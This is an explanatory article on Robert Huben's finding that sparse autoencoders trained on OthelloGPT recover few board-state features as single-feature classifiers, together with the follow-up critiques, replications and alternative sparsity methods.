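# Robert Huben's finding that sparse autoencoders recover few OthelloGPT board-state features

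## Why test sparse autoencoders on a model that plays Othello?

OthelloGPT is a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Researchers trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello to predict the next legal move. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simpler network that splits a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to understand one at a time. In March 2024, the interpretability researcher Robert Huben tested an SAE on his version of OthelloGPT. Classifiers trained with labels could read 180 facts about the board from the model, but his SAE had a good single-feature match for only 9 of those facts. He raised that count to 33 within days.

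The shortfall drew attention because many researchers hoped SAEs would eventually list everything a model represents. Checking such a list for gaps is fairly easy with Othello but very hard with ordinary text.

### The game and the model

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, and black moves first. A move is legal only if the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour enclose an unbroken line of one or more enemy discs along a row, column or diagonal. The enclosed discs then flip to the mover's colour.

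A square never empties once a player has filled it, so the list of moves shows directly which squares are still empty. A disc's colour is harder to work out, because a disc in the middle of the board can flip many times and finding its current colour means replaying the game. Corner discs never flip, because no line continues past a corner and an opponent therefore can't flank them. The centre squares never appear in the move list, which leaves 60 squares to play on.

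In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues built the original OthelloGPT to test whether a network that only predicts the next item in a sequence also forms a model of the process that generates the sequence. It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square. They trained the main version on 20 million games of random legal moves, with no board, colours or rules in the data. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team retrained the network without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which make up about a quarter of the game tree.

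For each move in the list, OthelloGPT computes a vector of 512 numbers called the residual stream. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, and the model makes its prediction from the final sum. If the model tracks the board, the information must be somewhere in these vectors.

### How researchers found the board

Researchers usually do such a search with a probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one chosen fact from a model's activations. They record the residual stream at many points in many games, compute the true board with an ordinary program, and train the probe to predict the board from the residual stream. A linear probe for a single square multiplies the residual stream's 512 numbers by a matrix to get three scores, one for each possible state of the square, and predicts the state with the highest score. Each state therefore has its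 own direction in the 512-dimensional space.

Li and colleagues labelled every square black, white or empty. Their linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% error for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small networks with a hidden layer, reduced the error to 1.7%. The team concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

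Nanda first showed in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the labels were the problem. OthelloGPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, whatever their colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each square as the mover's own, the enemy's or empty. The accuracy of linear probes on the same model rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

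The earlier failure is understandable, because "own" means black on black's turns and white on white's. A probe for "black" therefore has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, and no linear classifier can compute that exclusive-or from two separate directions. The 75% accuracy probably came from telling empty squares from filled ones. Averaged over a game, a little under half of the squares are empty, so a probe that separated empty from filled squares perfectly and guessed colour at random would score about 73 or 74%.

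Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model and found the same pattern, with a probe error of 0.5% from the sixth layer onwards. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reported that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, also learn the layout of the board from move lists.

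A probe can show that a fact is readable from a model's activations without showing that the model uses it. To test whether OthelloGPT uses the board state, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for one square to the residual stream, which should make later layers treat an enemy disc there as the mover's own. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the intervention, so the board directions do steer its output.

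In the experiments of Hazineh and colleagues, though, interventions worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no visible effect on the next move, although probes there were close to their peak accuracy. Nanda and colleagues found that, besides the contents of squares, the residual stream has linear directions for discs that had just flipped. They also saw that late in a game the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. A probe could easily tell empty squares from filled ones, with 98.9% accuracy after just the first layer's attention step.

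### What a sparse autoencoder does

A probe can only test for a fact that somebody has already thought of and labeled. As the black-and-white episode shows, choosing a slightly wrong fact can make the probe miss a representation that is there. SAEs are meant to find the directions without labels.

Reading individual neurons does not work well for this purpose. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap a little. The overlap does limited harm as long as few features are active at once. If this explanation is right, a method that looks for many directions, only a few of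 which are active on any input, might recover the features.

The sparse autoencoder in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which Huben co-wrote, takes as input an activation vector x, such as the 512 numbers of the residual stream.

1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix M, which has one row for each SAE feature, and adds a bias b. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. This gives a list of activation strengths, c = ReLU(Mx + b).
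2. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. This gives a reconstruction of the input, x̂ = Mᵀc.
3. Training adjusts M and b to make the loss small, where loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ cᵢ.

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is α times the sum of the activation strengths, and it pushes most of them to zero. The researchers want few active features, but a count changes in jumps and has no slope for training to follow, so they penalize the sum instead. They also fix the length of each direction at one, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by using longer directions and smaller strengths. A larger α gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between the two, with no bend in the curve to indicate a correct α. They used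 the same matrix for the encoder and decoder (tied weights), whereas Bricken and colleagues gave the decoder its own matrix.

Both papers raised hopes for SAEs. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features on a one-layer language model and found, for example, a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each feature from examples, then measured how well a language model could predict the feature's activity from the description alone. SAE features scored higher than neurons and several other kinds of direction, although the advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer. Their paper ends with an ambition called enumerative safety, which is to make a complete list of a model's features that might guarantee the model will not do something dangerous,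 such as deceive people.

That ambition requires the list of features to be complete, and there was little evidence that it was. Cunningham and colleagues wanted the dictionary to contain a close match for every true feature of the network, but their interpretability scores apply only to features that an SAE has already produced. When they replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with their SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 25 to 40. The increase shows that the reconstruction lost information, but not which features were missing. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had found no satisfactory single measure of success, and that toy models with known features had been crucial to their early progress.

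### A list made in advance

OthelloGPT is between a toy model and a real language model. Nobody designed its internal representations, but the rules of Othello suggest which features to look for before anyone trains an SAE. Each of the 64 squares is empty, holds the mover's disc or holds the opponent's disc, which gives 192 board-state features (four are never true, because the centre squares are never empty). Linear probes can confirm which of these features the activations contain. If a probe can easily recover a feature that the SAE has no match for, the SAE has missed information that was in the activations.

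Karvonen, Wright and colleagues later made the same case for board games in general in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), arguing that it is hard to anticipate which features a good dictionary for text should contain. They also said that the approach's main weakness is that it depends on what researchers expect to find. The probes establish that each board-state feature has a usable direction, but not that a sparse method should divide the activations by individual square.

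Counting matches requires a score that works the same way for probes and SAE features. Huben used AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random true case a higher score than a random false case. Suppose we use a feature's activation to detect whether a certain corner is empty. The activations are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 on three boards where the corner is empty, and 0.5 and 0.1 on two boards where it is filled. Pairing each empty-corner board with each filled-corner board gives six pairs. The empty-corner board has the higher activation in all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Huben counted anything above 0.9 as a good classifier.

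AUROC needs no cut-off between "on" and "off", and it does not depend on the scale of the activations. But it is demanding for SAE features, which are exactly zero on most inputs, because ties count as only half a win. A feature that is active on half of the true cases and never on a false one wins half the pairs and ties the other half, so its AUROC is only 0.75. To pass 0.9, it would have to be active on more than 80% of the true cases.

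Two groups had already trained SAEs on Othello models, but neither had counted how many board-state features the SAEs recovered. Girit and Rezaei (2023), in *Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks*, used the original OthelloGPT. Their SAEs with 8,192 features had a squared reconstruction error between 0.37 and 0.83, depending on the layer, while SAEs of the same size on Pythia-70M had errors between 0.06 and 0.15. They took this as a sign that sparse features are less suited to a model that reasons over several steps than to one that predicts text. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because raw squared error also grows with the size of the activations, which can differ between models. Many of the features made no sense to them. Some features in layer 4 did track the region of the next move. For example, 90% of the boards that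 activated one of these features came just before a move in the same small area near the bottom of the board.

He, Ge and colleagues (2024) reported more positive results in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a smaller Othello model, with six layers and a 128-number residual stream. They then fitted dictionaries of 1,024 features to the output of each attention and MLP layer, the two kinds of component that write to the residual stream. Features for the move just played appeared in the early layers, features for own and enemy discs in the middle, and features for empty squares and legal moves at the end. According to the paper, dictionary learning found all the types of feature that earlier work had found with probes.

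Finding a type of feature is much easier than finding all 192 board-state features. One feature for "e-2 holds the mover's own disc" is enough to count that type as found, even if no feature covers the other 63 squares, and He and colleagues gave no count by square. They interpreted each feature from the 2,048 boards, out of 1.2 million, that activated it most strongly, a procedure that can miss boards where the statement is true but the feature is inactive. At least one of the features they examined covered six squares at once. They also considered their training imperfect, because about 75% of the entries in each dictionary were never active on a test sample, which they attributed to too small a sparsity penalty. They noticed that Othello features are active far more often than features in language models. The rules make some of this unavoidable, since exactly 64 of the 192 board-state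 features are true at every point in every game.

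## What did Huben find, and did better training change it?

Huben trained his own OthelloGPT to the same design as the original by Li and colleagues, with about 25 million parameters. He trained it on 640,000 random games, using each twice, whereas Li and colleagues had used 20 million games. About 5% of his model's predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01% for theirs. Huben judged from the training curve that a few more orders of magnitude of data would have brought his model's error rate down to theirs, and he planned to repeat the work on the original model.

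### From 192 facts to 180

To find out which facts this weaker model contained, Huben trained 64 linear probes, one for each square, on the residual stream after layer 6. He used 100,000 labelled games and left out the first and last few turns, where probes are less accurate. The probes misclassified 10% of squares, compared with 0.5% for Hazineh and colleagues' best probes.

Huben built a classifier for a single fact, such as "this square is empty", by taking the probe's score for "empty" and subtracting the average of its scores for "own" and "enemy". He used the difference because the probe's prediction depends only on how its three scores differ, so adding the same amount to all three doesn't change it.

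Of the 192 classifiers, 180 had an AUROC above 0.9. The other 12 covered the three facts about each of the four centre squares. Four of these facts are never true, so their classifiers have no AUROC. Huben suggested that the model might treat the centre squares differently because they start the game filled. He called his 0.9 threshold "semi-arbitrary". A stricter threshold could have reduced the number of targets as well as the number of matches.

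The SAE took its input from the same layer and the same turns. It had 1,024 features, twice the number of dimensions in the residual stream, with tied weights, an encoder bias and no decoder bias. Huben trained it for four passes over 100,000 games, or roughly 5 million activation vectors per pass. He set the L1 penalty coefficient to 0.077 after trying a range of values to find the best balance between reconstruction and sparsity.

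On test games, the SAE had about 122 features active at a time (its L0) and left 17% of the variance in the activations unexplained. That L0 is high for a sparse code, but Huben accepted it because an SAE with one feature per board-state fact would need 64 active features at every moment, plus more for anything else the model represents.

### Nine features, all for empty squares

Huben scored every SAE feature as a classifier for every board-state feature. Nine features scored above 0.9, and each detected whether a particular square was empty. No feature scored above 0.9 at identifying whose disc was on a square. The highest score on that task was 0.86, for a corner square, and the highest for a non-corner square was 0.828.

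The successes were on the easier facts, which do not depend on tracking flips. Even the near miss was for a corner, where discs cannot be flipped, so a disc placed there an odd number of turns ago belongs to the enemy as long as nobody has had to pass. However, the model has already done much of the work of tracking flips in the residual stream, so the SAE did not have to do it, and the probes could recover the harder facts from the same vectors.

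To check that the result was not an accident of one run, Huben trained the SAE ten times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training data. The good classifiers kept appearing on the corners and the inner ring, the 12 squares around the centre. In some runs, corner features did pass 0.9 for telling own discs from enemy discs, but no features for other squares did. Huben guessed, but did not test, that the inner ring is prominent because players can move there from the start and those moves affect which later moves are legal.

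Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, later mapped the squares that SAE features classify best, using ten seeds and a model of the same dimensions. These were corners and edges in layer 1, and central squares and edges in layers 2 and 4. They concluded that SAEs give a more structured picture of the model than linear probes. Their maps can't be used to confirm or overturn Huben's count because they drew on the top 50 features with an AUROC above 0.7, and a feature can reach 0.7 while missing 60% of the true cases.

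### What the other features were doing

Since OthelloGPT is trained to predict legal moves, the SAE might have learned features for legality instead of the contents of squares. Many features did score well as detectors of a legal move on some square. But a move can be legal only on an empty square, so a feature that detects emptiness will also score well on legality. Suppose a square is filled on 80% of the boards where moving there is illegal. A perfect emptiness detector then scores every board where the move is legal above that 80% and ties with the remaining 20%, so its AUROC for legality is 0.9 even though it has no information about flanking. Huben looked at the distributions of activations and found that several apparent legal-move features were really empty-square features.

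For each of the 192 probe directions, he also found the SAE feature direction with the highest cosine similarity (1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular). The SAE directions were fairly close to the probe directions but did not match them. Huben argued that they did not need to match perfectly, because a similarity of 0.6 can be enough for a nearly perfect classifier.

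That makes the low AUROC scores more puzzling, but a feature with a similar direction is not necessarily a good classifier. Its activation also depends on its bias and on everything else in the residual stream that overlaps with its direction. A feature could point partly towards "this square holds an enemy disc" and still be zero on most boards where that is true.

One such feature, with a direction close to a probe's but a poor AUROC, had a clear meaning. Its activations fell into two separate groups, which did not correspond to whether any one square was empty, own or enemy. Huben found that on the boards that activated it most, the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white. The feature also responded, more weakly, when E2 to E6 in the next column were all white.

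This is a single example that Huben recognised by eye, and he had not analysed the great majority of the 1,024 features. He found Othello boards much harder to interpret than English text, and in most cases could only write a program to test one hypothesis at a time. The count of 9 therefore includes only features that matched his list, and it is unknown how many of the rest have a meaning. Several readers objected that single squares might be the wrong units to look for.

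### Was the autoencoder badly trained?

Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher who had also trained SAEs on OthelloGPT, worried that the tied weights and the missing decoder bias had made Huben's SAE worse. With tied weights, the SAE uses the same direction to detect a feature and to rebuild it. These uses can conflict when features overlap, because a good detector may need to tilt away from a feature's neighbours to avoid reacting to them. Huben soon trained an untied version, which found slightly more good classifiers, mainly in layers 2 to 4.

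Another reader thought the SAE was substantially undertrained. In this reader's experience, a log-log plot of unexplained variance against the number of active features should be a straight line across different penalties. Huben had chosen his penalty from runs that made one pass over the data, and his final run of four passes did clearly better than the curve from those runs. An SAE still improving that much has probably not finished learning. The reader suggested 10 or even 100 times more data, and Huben added more data to his list of next steps.

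Readers also proposed much larger dictionaries. Huben agreed that size was worth testing, and Karvonen and colleagues later tested it on Othello and chess. He had less room to vary the penalty, because training collapsed outside a narrow range of values. He doubted that ghost gradients, a technique for reviving features that never activate, would help much, since almost none of his features were dead.

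The base model was an obvious weakness. It got 5% of its moves wrong, so it may have represented the board imprecisely, and Huben accepted that an SAE should find clearer features more easily. But his probes had found facts about the board in this model, and he thought it worth knowing if an SAE could not match them. He also asked whether real language models would be trained well enough for SAEs, if SAEs worked only on well-trained models.

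The best evidence on this point came from a group in Nanda's stream of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. They had already trained SAEs on the original model by Li and colleagues, also at layer 6, with various dictionary sizes and L1 penalties. They called their results "extremely similar" to Huben's and said his report had made their own write-up unnecessary. This makes it unlikely that the weak model or one unlucky penalty caused the shortfall. However, the group reported the replication only in a short comment without counts, so it is unclear whether the better model would have given 9 good classifiers or 20.

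Bloom also asked how well OthelloGPT performs when the SAE's output replaces the original activations, which Huben had not tested. This can't be inferred from the 17% unexplained variance, because a small part of the variance can matter more to the model's predictions than a large part. Bloom suggested finding positions, perhaps early in the game, where the model is effectively perfect, and checking whether it stays perfect after the replacement.

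If the model began to make illegal moves, the SAE would have lost information about the board, and the low count could reflect a poor reconstruction. If the model kept playing legally, the SAE would have preserved the information in some form that single features do not show.

Bloom thought Huben's original summary overclaimed, because nobody understood OthelloGPT well enough to know that the SAE had failed. Huben replied that he had meant to show, from one case, that SAEs *may* miss such features, and he reworded the abstract.

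### From 9 to 33

Changing the layer made the biggest difference. A reader who was training SAEs with 512 to 1,024 features on the original model reported that features for single squares were more common in the middle layers than in the later ones, where they were rare and features more often stood for combinations of neighbouring squares. The reader thought this was because only the legality of each move matters by the end of the network, so the contents of individual squares become less relevant. This fits Hazineh and colleagues' earlier finding that editing the board representation changes the model's moves mostly when the edit is made in the middle layers.

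Huben then trained SAEs on the other layers of his own model and found the most good classifiers in layers 2 and 3, with up to 30 at layer 3. Almost all were for squares in the inner ring or on the outer edge of the board, and only one was for a square in the middle ring, the 20 squares between them. Untying the weights added a few more good classifiers but did not fix the shortage in the middle ring. Huben revised his headline number from 9 to 33 out of 180.

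Both numbers in the revised fraction, 33 out of 180, have problems. Huben counted 180 facts that probes could read at layer 6, and he used that number for earlier layers without reporting a new count. Probes usually do worse in early layers. Nanda and colleagues reported high accuracy on the original model by layer 4, and Du and colleagues found that accuracy rose with depth in theirs. Fewer than 180 facts may therefore have been readable at layer 3 of Huben's model, in which case the fraction makes the SAE look worse than it was. The gap between layers may be modest, since Hazineh and colleagues could read the board even from a model with only one layer.

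The shortfall would remain even if fewer board-state features were counted. Whether a square is empty is easy to read almost from the start of the network, and there are 60 such features outside the centre. Even if these had been the only features available at layer 3, 33 good classifiers would cover little more than half of them.

Huben's count of 33 is slightly higher than the number of different facts the features covered, because two features that detected the same fact about the same square were counted separately. Andrew Quaisley pointed this out in *Research Report: Alternative sparsity methods for sparse autoencoders with OthelloGPT* (2024), after repeating the experiment at layer 3 with untied weights and a bias in both the encoder and the decoder. Quaisley's SAE had good classifiers for 29 different facts, which Huben's method would have counted as 35. If duplicates were equally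 common in Huben's SAE, its 33 features covered about 27 facts.

### Other ways to make features sparse

Quaisley was mainly interested in a drawback of the L1 penalty called shrinkage. The penalty grows with the strength of each activation, so it weakens the activations of features that should be strongly active. In June 2024, Quaisley tested several alternatives to the penalty on Huben's model, again with 100,000 games and four passes.

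| Method | How it limits activity | Facts with a good classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | It does not | 1 |
| "Freshman's dream" penalty | Penalises the squared sum of activations divided by the sum of their squares | 21 |
| Without-top-k penalty | Penalises only activations outside the k largest | 28 |
| L1 penalty | Penalises the sum of activations | 29 |
| Plain top-k | Keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero | 34 |
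| Smoothed L0 penalty | Penalises an approximate count of active features | 38 |
| Dimension reduction | Keeps a number of large activations that varies with the input | 43 |
| Leaky top-k | Keeps the k largest and shrinks the rest | 45 |

Sparsity matters, since the same network found only one fact when trained without a sparsity penalty. The smoothed L0 penalty replaces the sudden jump from "off" to "on" with an S-shaped curve, which provides a gradient for training. Once an activation is well past the top of the curve, strengthening it adds almost nothing to the penalty, so there is much less shrinkage. The "freshman's dream" penalty did worse than L1, even though it also measures a count. If k features are equally active and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly k, however strong the activations are.

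Leaky top-k was the most successful method. It leaves activations unchanged if they are at least b, the kth-largest activation, and multiplies the rest by ε/b, where ε is a small constant. For example, with k = 2 and ε = 0.5, the activations 8, 4, 2 and 1 become 8, 4, 0.25 and 0.125. Quaisley's best SAE used k = 70 and ε = 0.5.

Dimension reduction replaces the fixed k with a cut-off chosen for each input from the sizes of its activations, because some inputs may need more features than others. In Quaisley's example, activations of 60, 50, 40, 30, 9 and 8 look like four large and two small, while 60, 50, 15, 14, 14 and 12 look like two large and four small. The method shrinks the small values instead of removing them. Its best SAE was much sparser than the others, with 3.8% of activations above 0.01, but it left more variance unexplained (18.5%, against 13.2% for leaky top-k).

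Part of the rise from 29 to 45 may come from how AUROC treats zeros. Plain top-k sets many activations to exactly zero, which leaves many boards tied. The leaky version keeps small activations for features outside the top k, and even tiny differences between them can break ties in the right direction. So an SAE could gain good classifiers without learning better directions. Quaisley did not separate the two effects. One way to do so would be to set the leaky SAE's small activations to zero after training and count the good classifiers again.

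Dead features may also have worsened plain top-k's results. About 15% of the features in its best SAE never activated, while the leaky versions had no dead features. A researcher who had worked on top-k SAEs replied that initializing the decoder as the transpose of the encoder should prevent dead features at this scale. Quaisley had not known of that method.

The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the L1 baseline got less tuning. For most methods, Quaisley trained a batch of about 8 to 16 SAEs, counted good classifiers only for the promising ones, and used the results to choose settings for another batch. The L1 baseline was a single SAE with tied weights and the penalty Huben had chosen for layer 6. More tuning might have raised its score. Quaisley presented the experiments as a search for methods worth studying further and did not consider them strong evidence for replacing L1.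 The experiments also used no more data than Huben had, so they do not resolve the objection about undertraining. The best SAE still lacked a good classifier for three quarters of the 180 facts.

The choice of architecture also mattered in a later test on the original model. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tried to detect illegal moves from how far the layer-5 activations shift from one move to the next. Their detector had an AUROC of about 0.68 on the residual stream. It scored higher on the features of some of the eight types of SAE they tried, reaching about 0.75 with a gated SAE. This type of SAE decides whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. But the detector measures the shift across all features together, so a better score does not mean that more features match single squares.

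## Should one autoencoder feature match one square?

Huben's counts of 9 and 33 both rest on the assumption that a successful SAE would have a separate feature for each statement about a square. Joseph Bloom questioned this assumption as soon as the first count appeared. Apart from features for legal moves, he saw no clear reason for the common expectation that SAE features would line up with the probe directions for own and enemy discs.

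### Bloom's objection and Huben's reply

Bloom starts from the fact that an SAE is trained without labels, so researchers can't choose which concepts it will use. SAEs do recover the true features of simple toy models, but nobody knows OthelloGPT's true features. A probe can't identify them, because it shows only that information is present in the activations. The model might store that information in some other form, such as a code that spreads each fact over several directions. Du and colleagues similarly argue that probes measure how accessible a feature is but do not separate features that overlap or combine.

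The intervention experiments partly address this point by showing that the model uses the information. But a successful edit does not show that the model stores each square separately.

Bloom also expected the L1 penalty to cause problems even if the model represented a fact A by itself. An SAE might learn one feature for "A and B" and another for "A and some alternative to B", but none for A alone.

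If the model itself works with groups of squares, an SAE that finds groups is describing it correctly, and Huben was looking for the wrong features. If the penalty creates the groups, the SAE is distorting the model's features, and Huben's complaint remains valid, with the penalty as a better explanation for it.

Huben replied that OthelloGPT might contain two descriptions of the board, one that people understand and one that is alien to them. An SAE could then produce many interpretable features and still miss the description people understand. He wanted to show by example that this can happen, and he asked what it would mean in a far more capable system.

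Huben's argument requires only that the activations contain a description of the board that people can use and that the SAE misses it. Single squares need not be the model's true units. The probes show that the activations contain such a description. Whether the SAE misses it depends on whether "misses" means that no single feature matches a square or that all the features together do not contain the board state.

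If Bloom's view is right, combinations of SAE features should classify the board well. Bloom suggested testing this with sparse probes, classifiers limited to a few features each. Huben agreed that SAEs could plausibly fail by merging features and said someone should run the test.

### Why a sparsity penalty can merge squares

Suppose the model represents white discs on different squares as unit vectors at right angles to each other, and adds these vectors together. If five squares in a column are all white, like the F2 to F6 group that one of Huben's features detected, the sum of their vectors has length √5, or about 2.24.

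An SAE can rebuild this sum perfectly with either five features or one. Using five features, each with strength 1, gives an L1 penalty of 5. Using one feature that points along the sum, with strength √5, gives a penalty of about 2.24, which is less than half as large.

Huben's SAE had 1,024 features, enough to represent the board in pairs of squares but not in groups of four. Using one feature for each of a square's three possible states takes 192 features. Exactly one of them is active per square, so the sparsity penalty is 64 on every board. If the SAE instead divides the board into 32 pairs, each pair has nine possible states, which takes 288 features and lowers the penalty to 32 × √2, or about 45. Groups of four would lower it to 32 but take 1,296 features.

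Replacing the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active features does not remove the incentive, since one active feature is still fewer than five. This may be why Quaisley's alternatives to L1 improved the count but left most facts without a match.

The calculation assumes that the five directions are orthogonal. If each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.2, their sum has length 3 and the saving is smaller. The calculation also assumes that the encoder can detect the full combination. With four of the five discs present, the combined direction gives a signal of 4/√5, or 1.79, compared with 2.24 for all five. In an SAE with tied weights, like Huben's first one, a bias that keeps the feature off at 1.79 leaves a strength of only 0.45 when all five discs are present. Such a feature must either respond to partial matches or contribute too little to the reconstruction.

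Board-state features also fit poorly with the assumption that only a few features are active at once, since on any board 64 of the 192 statements are true. However, Huben's SAE had about 122 active features on an average input, so the sparsity penalty did not rule out using 64 of them for the squares.

### Can the features together rebuild the board?

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether SAE features collectively represent the board. They trained more than 500 SAEs on residual stream activations after the sixth layer of Li and colleagues' original model. Each SAE had 4,096 or 8,192 features, 8 or 16 times the width of the residual stream, and trained on 300 million tokens. Huben's SAE had trained on about 20 million activation vectors, counting repeats. The new experiment therefore addressed the weak base model, small dictionary and short training in Huben's experiment all at once.

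The group also changed the test. Huben had looked for features with both high precision and high recall, while the group looked for high precision alone. Precision is the share of a feature's activations for which a given statement about the board is true, and recall is the share of true cases that activate the feature. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen explains that the change was partly motivated by studies of chess experts, who remember realistic positions much better than random ones, which suggests that they store patterns of pieces instead of single squares.

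The group used two scores based on F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when P and R are both high. Both scores treat a feature as "on" when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum.

**Coverage** measures how well single features match single statements. For each statement, such as "this square holds the mover's disc", the researchers find the SAE feature with the highest F1, then average these scores over all statements.

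**Board reconstruction** measures how much of the board the features contain together:

1. On 1,000 games, the researchers label each SAE feature with every statement that is true at least 95% of the time when the feature is on.
2. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a statement is true if any active feature has that label.
3. They compare the predicted board with the real one and average the F1 scores over all positions.

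A feature might be on only when five particular squares all hold the mover's discs. As a classifier for any one of those squares, it has perfect precision. If it is on for only 10% of the boards where that square holds the mover's disc, though, its F1 is 0.18. It therefore adds little to coverage, but in board reconstruction it supplies five correct discs whenever it is on.

The best Othello scores were:

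| Source | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained OthelloGPT | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 |

As Bloom's prediction implies, the SAE features together contained most of the board, although single features often matched single squares poorly. The random model's low score shows that the labelling procedure cannot produce a board from arbitrary features. Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern in a chess model, where the best SAEs scored 0.48 on coverage and 0.85 on reconstruction. They attributed the gap to the many features that represent configurations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3.

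The test is more lenient than the one Bloom proposed because it can use every labelled feature in the dictionary, not just a few. Labelling the features also requires the true board, so someone who did not already know that the contents of squares mattered could not have done it. The high reconstruction score therefore does not resolve Huben's concern about finding unfamiliar concepts.

The SAEs also account for only part of the method's success. Karvonen later applied the same method to the model's MLP neurons, without an SAE, and found that it worked surprisingly well, although SAEs did better.

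The coverage score also cannot be compared directly with Huben's count, because both new scores cover only own and enemy discs. All nine of Huben's original matches were for empty squares, and his layer-6 SAE had no good classifier for own or enemy discs.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the larger dictionaries scored better on both measures, which does not fit the simplest version of the merging argument. If extra space went only to larger combinations, a larger dictionary should match single squares less well. Perhaps a large dictionary has room for both single squares and combinations.

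### How high was the coverage score?

Cao and colleagues later pointed out that the code for the coverage score leaves out the 64 statements about empty squares but still divides by all 192. Even a perfect SAE would therefore score only 128/192, or 0.667. They left their own scores uncorrected so that readers could compare them with the earlier results.

If the same cap applies to the 2024 result, the SAE's coverage of 0.52 rescales to 0.78 on a range from 0 to 1. For a feature with 95% precision, an F1 of 0.52 means catching a little over a third of the true cases, and an F1 of 0.78 means catching about two thirds.

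Whether the cap applies is unresolved. The 2024 paper defines the Othello list as 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 statements, and dividing by 128 would give no cap. The linear probes' coverage of 0.99, in the same table, would be impossible under a cap of 0.667 unless the researchers scored the probes separately. Karvonen's public guide to the scoring code in *SAE_BoardGameEval* shows that the code stores each board with a separate entry for each class, which is compatible with either divisor.

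The random model's score is a hint that the cap does apply. A feature that is always on has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of boards where the statement is true. Averaged over a game, a square holds the mover's disc a little over a quarter of the time, and the enemy's disc about as often. An always-on feature would have an average F1 of about 0.4 without containing any information about the board. The random model's SAE scored only 0.27, about two thirds of 0.4. This evidence is indirect because the SAE may not have had a feature that was on nearly all the time.

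If the hint is right, even an uninformative feature would score about 0.4 on the corrected scale. A coverage of 0.78 would then need to be compared with 0.4 as well as with 1, the score for a perfect match.

The reconstruction score does not have this problem, but it depends heavily on the type of SAE. Cao and colleagues compared eight types, using SAEs released by Karvonen's group for five of them. They chose SAEs with similar sparsity, each with 8,192 features, of which between 184 and 260 were active on average. Reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. The 0.95 from 2024 was the best result of a large search, so it shows what an SAE can achieve on this model rather than what is typical.

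### What units does the model itself use?

High reconstruction with lower coverage fits both of Bloom's explanations. The model might work with groups of squares, or the SAE might merge squares that the model represents separately. Choosing between them requires evidence about how OthelloGPT computes the board.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) concluded in *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* that the model probably computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area. For example, when a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are filled, one rule shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "enemy". The rule is sometimes wrong, such as when B4 was already the mover's own disc, and later layers then correct the result.

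Such a rule changes several squares together. The neurons involved in choosing moves also respond to groups of squares. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detected, with an F1 score above 0.99, a set of patterns that all make the same move legal. When they switched off such neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5% on average, so the neurons affect the output.

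This makes it plausible that an SAE feature for several squares describes something real in the model. But the report was interim, and the team could not rule out that the model also uses a single compact algorithm. The neurons they studied are in the MLP layers, while Huben's SAE took its input from the residual stream, where the model could still store the resulting board state square by square.

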